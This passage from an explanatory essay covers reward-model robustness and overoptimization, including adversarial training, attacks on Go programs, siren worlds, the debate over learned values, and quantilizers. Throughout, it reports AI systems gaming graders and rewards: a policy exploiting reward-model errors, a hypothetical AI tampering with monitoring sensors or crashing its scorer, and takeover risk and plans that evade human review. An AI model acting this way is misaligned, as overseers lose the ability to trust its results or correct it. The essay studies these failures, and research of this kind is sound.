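On instructions, training on one reward model made the chatbots worse, while with the ensemble they ended up about where they had started. On summaries, the ensemble was worse than the single model every time. This may be partly because its members were smaller, though larger ones did not help the smallest chatbot. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run.

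SignCert-PO uses one reward model but gives less weight to verdicts that a small change in that model would reverse. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Let $A_j$ be the difference between answer $j$'s score and the average, $h_j$ the list of features from which the reward model's last layer computes the score, and $\bar{h}$ the average of these lists. The smallest change to the last layer's weights that would reverse the sign of $A_j$ has size

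$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}$$

and the method multiplies the answer's effect on training by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the average. Then $\Delta_j$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so training promotes the first answer slightly less than usual and makes the second *less* likely.

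This method is similar to the flattened rewards for image generators, except that it changes the reward model's weights instead of the picture. It worked better than the ensemble in all six settings. But when Ono and colleagues reduced the KL penalty to 0.001, quality collapsed with or without the method, so it still depended on keeping the policy fairly close to the reference model.

### What adversarial training leaves uncorrected

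Research on robustness has mostly studied small changes to real inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites DiffPure, then a leading defence for image classifiers. A classifier using DiffPure labelled 74% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 43% after an attacker changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a classifier resists fooling images, which are far from any photograph. A robust classifier can guide an image generator well partly because the generator stays close to real photographs, but a policy in a long reinforcement-learning run may move much further from the responses its reward model was trained on.

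Adversarial training can also hide errors from an attack without removing them. The essay cites an experiment in which networks trained on images with small changes resisted the usual gradient attacks because their gradients had become uninformative near the training images. Adversarial examples made for a different network still fooled them. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if developers used the same attack in training. The evidence for Adv-RM has this limitation, because the attack that stopped working after two rounds had also supplied the training data. The search that produced high-scoring gibberish would be a harder test.

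Every adversarial example also needs a correct label. Adv-RM assumes that the attacker's response is worse than the ordinary one. On the two Nemotron models, people agreed with this assumption in about 80% of cases, so roughly one pair in five would have had a wrong or doubtful label. For subtler errors, experts have to provide the labels.

For *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), two New York attorneys drafted or revised legal questions and sound answers. A language model then rewrote each answer to contain one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the argument, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. With some general-purpose examples added, the dataset had 1,203 pairs. Eight open reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the pairs used for testing. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one model preferred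 the sound answer only 21% of the time.

Liu and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. They took pairs in which a reward model had preferred the flawed answer, calculated the average difference between the features of the flawed and sound answers, and removed the direction of that difference from the last layer's weights. For the model that did so badly on caveats, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 82.9% on the targeted types of flaw and barely changed on the other types, from 84.8% to 84.4%. The correction fixed only flaws that experts had already identified.

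Errors that the reward model shares with its raters are harder to fix. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people often accepted wrong answers with convincing arguments. If raters like these label the adversarial examples, they will prefer some of the wrong answers, and adversarial training will teach the reward model to keep scoring those answers highly. A reward model that perfectly predicted the raters' choices, including their mistakes, would pass any robustness test based on their labels.

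### Does robustness improve with scale?

Larger models are not reliably more robust, but they respond better to adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested text classifiers ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters against attacks that added a few tokens to a text to change the classifier's answer. Two of the tasks used the kind of preference data used to train reward models.

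On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest classifier but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, making the classifier more than 50 times larger made it easier to fool. Liu and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. A reward model with 20 billion parameters did better than a smaller one from the same family (79.9% against 70.0%) but worse than 3- and 8-billion-parameter models from another family (82.8% and 84.1%).

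Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to become equally robust.

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size, if a developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less computation than attack.

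Larger models were also more robust to some unfamiliar attacks. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers to resist attacks that add tokens to the end of a text. The larger classifiers kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared slightly earlier, but no classifier reliably resisted tokens at the beginning.

Go provides a test with certain labels, because the rules determine who won. It also has programs that play far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), an adversary trained by reinforcement learning won over 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo's weights stayed fixed, as a reward model's do in ordinary RLHF. Even amateurs could beat the adversary. It won against KataGo by leading the program to form a ring of stones and capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo did not detect.

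Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this attack. KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which they trained a defender against the latest adversary and then an adversary against the new defender. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

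| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Hand-made examples in training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

In these games, the defenders examined 65,536 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. Training the adversary in the second row took only 26% as much computation as training the program it attacked.

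The defended programs could resist attacks they had trained on. The final defender from the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries at this level of search. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. People find these variations equally easy to handle, so the programs had apparently learned particular versions of the trick and not the general idea. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, though finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

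This is discouraging for reward models, which have less reliable labels than Go and face a far wider range of inputs. It also suggests that better average performance won't remove the problem by itself. However, the defences made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the final defender in 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096.

### When robustness would be enough

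A reward model doesn't have to be perfect to make unlimited optimization safe, but its errors need a strict limit. Let $V$ be the true value of an answer and $r$ its score on the same scale. Suppose that the reward model never overrates an answer by more than $a$, and that it underrates the best possible answer, $y^*$, by at most $b$. If $\hat{y}$ is the answer with the highest score, then

$$V(\hat{y}) \ge r(\hat{y}) - a \ge r(y^*) - a \ge V(y^*) - a - b$$

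The middle step holds because no answer scores higher than $\hat{y}$. If $a$ and $b$ are both half a point on a ten-point scale, the chosen answer is at most one point worse than the best one, no matter how long the search runs.

The limit on overrating has to hold for every answer the policy could produce, including kinds nobody has thought to test. None of these experiments establishes such a limit for a reward model. Keeping the policy near a reference model makes the limit easier to achieve, because it then matters only for answers the policy is likely to give. The true value $V$ must also be what people actually want, so the labels have to come from experts, observed outcomes or other checks that a persuasive answer can't influence.

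In practice, a reward model may only need to remain reliable until training ends. An opponent in Go can keep training until it finds a weakness, but in RLHF the developer decides how long the policy trains. Adv-RM allows two to three times as many training steps, which could be enough as long as the developer has an independent way to tell when the reward model is starting to fail. But a more capable policy might find the remaining errors in fewer steps.

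How much error is acceptable depends on the consequences. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* would consider robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if people could still trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. By this standard, a reward model that slightly overrates bullet points is acceptable, but one that very occasionally gives its highest score to a fatal drug dose is not, even if its average error is smaller.

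## What follows for systems that optimize hard against learned human values?

A chatbot trained on a flawed reward model writes worse answers. Some researchers expect a far more serious failure from a future AI system that searches through plans for the real world and carries out whichever one a learned model of human values scores highest. Their argument has four steps:

1. A learned model of human values has errors.
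2. Some of these errors are large overestimates, so certain bad plans score higher than any good plan.
3. A strong search over plans finds one of these overrated plans.
4. The system therefore carries out a bad plan.

The earlier experiments support the first premise well, since every learned judge in them made errors. They support the second for some judges. CLIP scored unrecognizable images above real paintings, and a leading reward model scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. But those judges scored finished pictures or answers. The value of a plan depends on its consequences, which someone has to predict, and none of the experiments tested a judge of plans.

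Whether the third premise holds depends on the search method. Gradient ascent easily found images that AlexNet scored too highly, while random pixel changes mostly failed to. Choosing among 16 ordinary chatbot answers usually works well. The experiments don't test the disastrous version of the conclusion, since their bad results were ugly pictures or wrong answers. A disaster would also require a system with enough power to cause one.

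### Siren worlds

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made an early version of this argument in 2014, about entire futures. Suppose a hostile superintelligent AI has to design future worlds for people to inspect, and any world they approve becomes real. The AI must otherwise follow the rules, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. It would design what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides enormous suffering. The suffering could go unnoticed because a future world is vastly more complicated than any inspection of it.

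The hostile AI is there only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds for the one that inspectors like best could return a siren world that nobody designed. (Armstrong got the idea from a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that involved a search of roughly this kind.)

Siren worlds may be rarer than wonderful ones, because they need both suffering and the machinery to conceal it. Armstrong therefore adds a second category, *marketing worlds*, which contain no deliberate evil and are simply as appealing to inspectors as a world can be. A good world is unlikely to beat them. In a competition for the highest score on a known happiness scale, a ruler of puppets that can display any feeling on command would have an advantage over a ruler of happy, independent people. The first ruler can devote everything the puppets do to the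 score, while the happy people spend much of their time on other things.

More checks would not necessarily help. If developers apply a summary score, then an automated test, then a human inspection, an unlimited search returns a world that passes all three. Borji's search did the same on a small scale once its objective included the detector's measure.

Armstrong proposes searching less, either by setting a moderate standard and picking at random among the worlds that meet it, or by inspecting only a few worlds. The best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a marketing world, but it is also unlikely to be good. Armstrong guesses that finding a good one would take at least a trillion, and the risk of picking a marketing world grows with the number inspected. A better option might be to consider only the futures that could result from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. These roughly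 33 million futures are more likely to include a good one than 33 million random worlds are. This fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that optimizes for the inspectors' approval.

Lowering the standard doesn't by itself improve what inspectors fail to measure. A random world with a moderate score may be mediocre in those respects too. A lower standard helps only if ordinary acceptable worlds greatly outnumber deceptive ones, and nobody knows how many there are of each.

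### Are the errors small?

Katja Grace disputes the second premise in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that human value is "fragile". If a description of what people value left out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might repeat one perfect moment forever.

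Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and people make the same kind of mistake when they write down human values from memory and leave out boredom. Nearly all the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits look normal, although Grace remembers one made of neon green goo.

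If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, their values might differ from ours only slightly. Such differences may be tolerable, since people's values also differ. Grace also can't think of a set of values that would be disastrous despite being close enough to ours to result from plenty of training. The main exception is an AI that only pretends to share our values during training, because its real values could be almost anything.

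Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that an error in the learned values would be harmless if it were small for every possible outcome. The same condition would make unlimited optimization against a reward model safe. They instead expect the learned values to be nearly right in ordinary situations and completely wrong in a few others.

The main example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it. The readings look excellent, so people approve, and a model trained on their approval also gives a high score. More training examples of the same kind would not correct this error, because the labels are wrong. The variety of human values also does little to predict this error, since almost everyone would object to the tampering if they knew about it.

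Jenner and Treutlein argue that generated portraits show a network can produce good samples from an existing range of examples. To get results better than any example, developers would need another method, and the obvious one is to search for whatever a scoring model rates highest. When the scoring model is a face detector, the highest-scoring image is not a face.

Suppose that one generated portrait in 10,000 is green goo. Someone who looks at 100 portraits has a 1% chance of seeing any. If a program instead generates 50,000 portraits and keeps the one that a judge scores highest, there is a 99% chance that the 50,000 include some goo, and the program will keep it if the judge overrates goo enough. The generator is equally good in both cases. We can therefore learn very little about the result of a search from its ordinary samples, because that result depends on the judge's worst errors.

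A face generator produces a normal face when the random numbers it starts from are all set to zero, their most probable value. Some defenders of the analogy point to this as the generator's own "most facelike" image. But the face is typical, and people don't optimize hard to get typical results. The most typical essay, for example, would be of little use to someone who wants an outstanding one.

Those portraits came from a GAN, so their generator did train against a learned classifier, but that classifier kept learning from real photographs. There are no such examples of plans that are better than any human plan. This supports Jenner and Treutlein's claim that success with faces does not carry over to superhuman performance.

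Their reply is less convincing as an argument against every kind of optimization. Optimization can fall anywhere between drawing one sample and finding the highest possible score, and guided image generators produced better pictures by going part of the way. A developer who wants a plan as good as the best of a million samples needs a judge that badly overrates far fewer than one plan in a million. Grace's optimism about learned values could therefore be right for modest improvements on human plans but wrong for extreme ones.

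### Does an agent have to search for its judge's errors?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to the third premise. In 2022 he was about 95% confident that developers would not train a judge that could withstand an agent as intelligent as the one proposing the plans. He concluded that developers should avoid building agents that aim for high scores from a judge, because such an agent looks for plans that the judge overrates.

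In Turner's main example, a mother can choose whether her child will care about working hard or about getting a high rating from her for hard work. A child who cares about working hard gains nothing by fooling her, but a child who cares about the rating will look for ways to fool her as it grows smarter, because a plan that she wrongly rates highly is just as good for it as real work.

The same distinction applies to an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Suppose it can crash its scoring program in a way that makes it report an infinite score. An AI that judges plans by how many diamonds they will produce rejects this plan, since it produces none, while an AI that judges plans by the score it expects to receive carries it out.

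Turner thinks human values don't work like a score to be maximized. In this view, a person's love of candy consists of many small influences on their decisions. One leads them to reach for candy when they see it, and another leads them to plan a trip to buy some when they're hungry. If one of these influences were removed, the person would still like candy. No single number in the brain represents the value of candy, so a search has no such number to push to an extreme.

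An agent that can reflect on its own thinking would also have a reason to avoid plans that might deceive it. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that being fooled will leave it with fewer. It may still make mistakes. One critic imagined the hard-working child reading a popular book on neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on its brain to cure its distraction. Turner accepted that this could happen but pointed out that the child was not looking for ways to deceive itself.

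Critics asked how the second child would get its values. The mother might accidentally instil a love of challenges, and the child would then enrol in harder courses and get worse grades. Similarly, trainers who reward an AI for diamonds might also reward it for a picture that they mistake for real diamonds. The AI could then come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them with all its intelligence.

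The chatbot experiments support these critics, because training is itself a search. Reinforcement learning found an error in the reward model and trained the policy to exploit it by putting "galactic" in nearly all its stories. The policy didn't need to want a high score or look for errors. Turner also says that reward shapes a model without necessarily making it want reward, so his proposal removes the search from the agent's reasoning but not from its training.

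Ordinary training also doesn't reliably produce the second kind of child. The late version of OpenAI's o3 changed its behavior according to what it believed its grader would reward, which is closer to the first kind. However, that was a single model without safety training, so it doesn't show that this behavior is inevitable.

Another reply is that Turner's approach moves the conflict between agent and judge without removing it. Suppose that an AI values diamonds directly and finds a cheaper way to make them that adds some impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. With a vast number of factories, even a saving of 0.001% is worth a lot of thought, so the AI will keep testing the limits of the concept. If its idea of a diamond differs from ours, it may fill its warehouses with stones that we would call worthless. The AI would consider what we call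 exploiting an error to be a clever improvement.

Turner's critics also think a judge could be much better than he assumes. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan, and reject any plan that makes the agent more capable without improving the judge. Considering only two or three plans offers no protection by itself, because the process that proposed them may already have selected them for the wrong qualities.

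The two sides moved closer together in the discussion. A commenter who defended Turner's view agreed that agents with directly instilled values were not obviously better than agents that aim to satisfy a judge, but still found them more promising on balance. Turner's main critic leaned slightly towards agents that aim to satisfy a judge, because people often don't know in advance what they want an AI to value, and using a judge gives them time to work it out.

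### Limiting the search with quantilizers

Even if the judge has large errors, developers can limit how likely a search is to select them. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* for this purpose. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, introduces the problem with a stock-trading AI. If the AI's only goal is to make money, that goal gives it no reason to avoid accidentally causing a crash.

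A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the strategies of ordinary human traders. It ranks these actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how common each one was to begin with. If $p(a)$ is the trusted probability of action $a$, the new probability is

$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} p(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

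No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c(a)] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times its ordinary level, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose an ordinary trading strategy has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a one-in-ten-million chance, no matter how poorly the proxy score reflects the risk of a crash.

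The bound also applies to the earlier example of a judge that hugely overrates one nonsense candidate in 1,000. All the nonsense ends up in the top 1%, where it makes up a tenth of the candidates:

| Top fraction $q$ | Share of nonsense | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.00 |

A quantilizer can therefore also overoptimize if $q$ is too small. Its advantage is that developers can calculate the worst case in advance if they know how often the trusted distribution produces bad outcomes.

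Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee. The winner is always one of n ordinary candidates, so no candidate becomes more than n times as likely as before. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with $q$ = 1% therefore have the same limit of 100, but in this example the quantilizer's average proxy score is 3.43, compared with 3.22 for best-of-100. *When to use quantilization* explains this difference with Taylor's proof that quantilizing achieves the highest possible proxy score under a fixed limit on how much more likely any action may become.

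A KL penalty sets no such limit. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, a policy made a certain kind of response $10^{13}$ times as common while adding almost no KL divergence. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1% could make that response at most 100 times as common, so it would still be extremely rare.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If ordinary actions sometimes have terrible long-term effects, multiplying the expected harm by 100 may be unacceptable. The guarantee also requires each action to be a complete plan. Suppose a trader makes ten trades in a row and picks each from the top 10% of ordinary trades. Each trade may look normal, but the sequence can be $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be under ordinary trading. A one-in-a-billion risk of a crash could then become a certainty. Quantilizing over whole sequences avoids this, but it requires a way to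 sample and score them.

A harder problem is that a quantilizer gives up much of the benefit of a powerful search. With $q$ = 1%, it does about as well as the better human traders. Jenner and Treutlein expect people to want AI for goals that all of humanity can't yet achieve, such as preventing every disease, and these will require plans that people would almost never come up with. If a suitable plan appears once in a trillion sampled human plans, $q$ has to be about one in a trillion, and the bound allows a trillion times the ordinary harm. Some critics consider quantilizers a dead end for this reason, or because even a limited goal can conflict with human interests. Quantilizers seem better suited to tasks where a moderate improvement on human performance is enough.

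### Opinion in 2026

Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover. According to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

This warning concerns what training does to a model, which is also where Turner's critics saw the main danger. It applies even if the AI doesn't search through whole futures. In the experiments on chatbots and image generators, many of the models learned to raise their scores in ways nobody wanted, which supports the part of the warning about gaming. The experiments provide no direct evidence that such models would try to take control.

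The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are much less worried. They made their case in 2025 and were not replying to Christiano. According to *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, the AI Futures Project's critique of their views, they expect advanced AI to spread slowly through society and think strict limits apply to the speed of AI progress. They also think people can reduce the risk enough by controlling AI systems, even if the systems' values are wrong.

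The thesis about control bears most directly on the four-step argument because, if it is true, disaster need not follow even when the system chooses a bad plan. People could review the plan, restrict what the system can do or stop it partway through. These measures would work against an obviously bad plan, just as anyone can reject a picture of static labelled "lion". They are less reliable against a plan that a search has selected for its appeal to reviewers. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people accepted more of a chatbot's wrong answers after it was trained on human preferences.

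Jenner and Treutlein think it quite likely that trial and error will stop working too soon, though they acknowledge that their disagreement with sceptics may depend on this point. Developers will presumably not release a system they know will cause a disaster, but they might not notice a slow decline, or their methods might work up to a certain level of capability and then fail suddenly. Grace finds many gaps in the case for disaster but still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.
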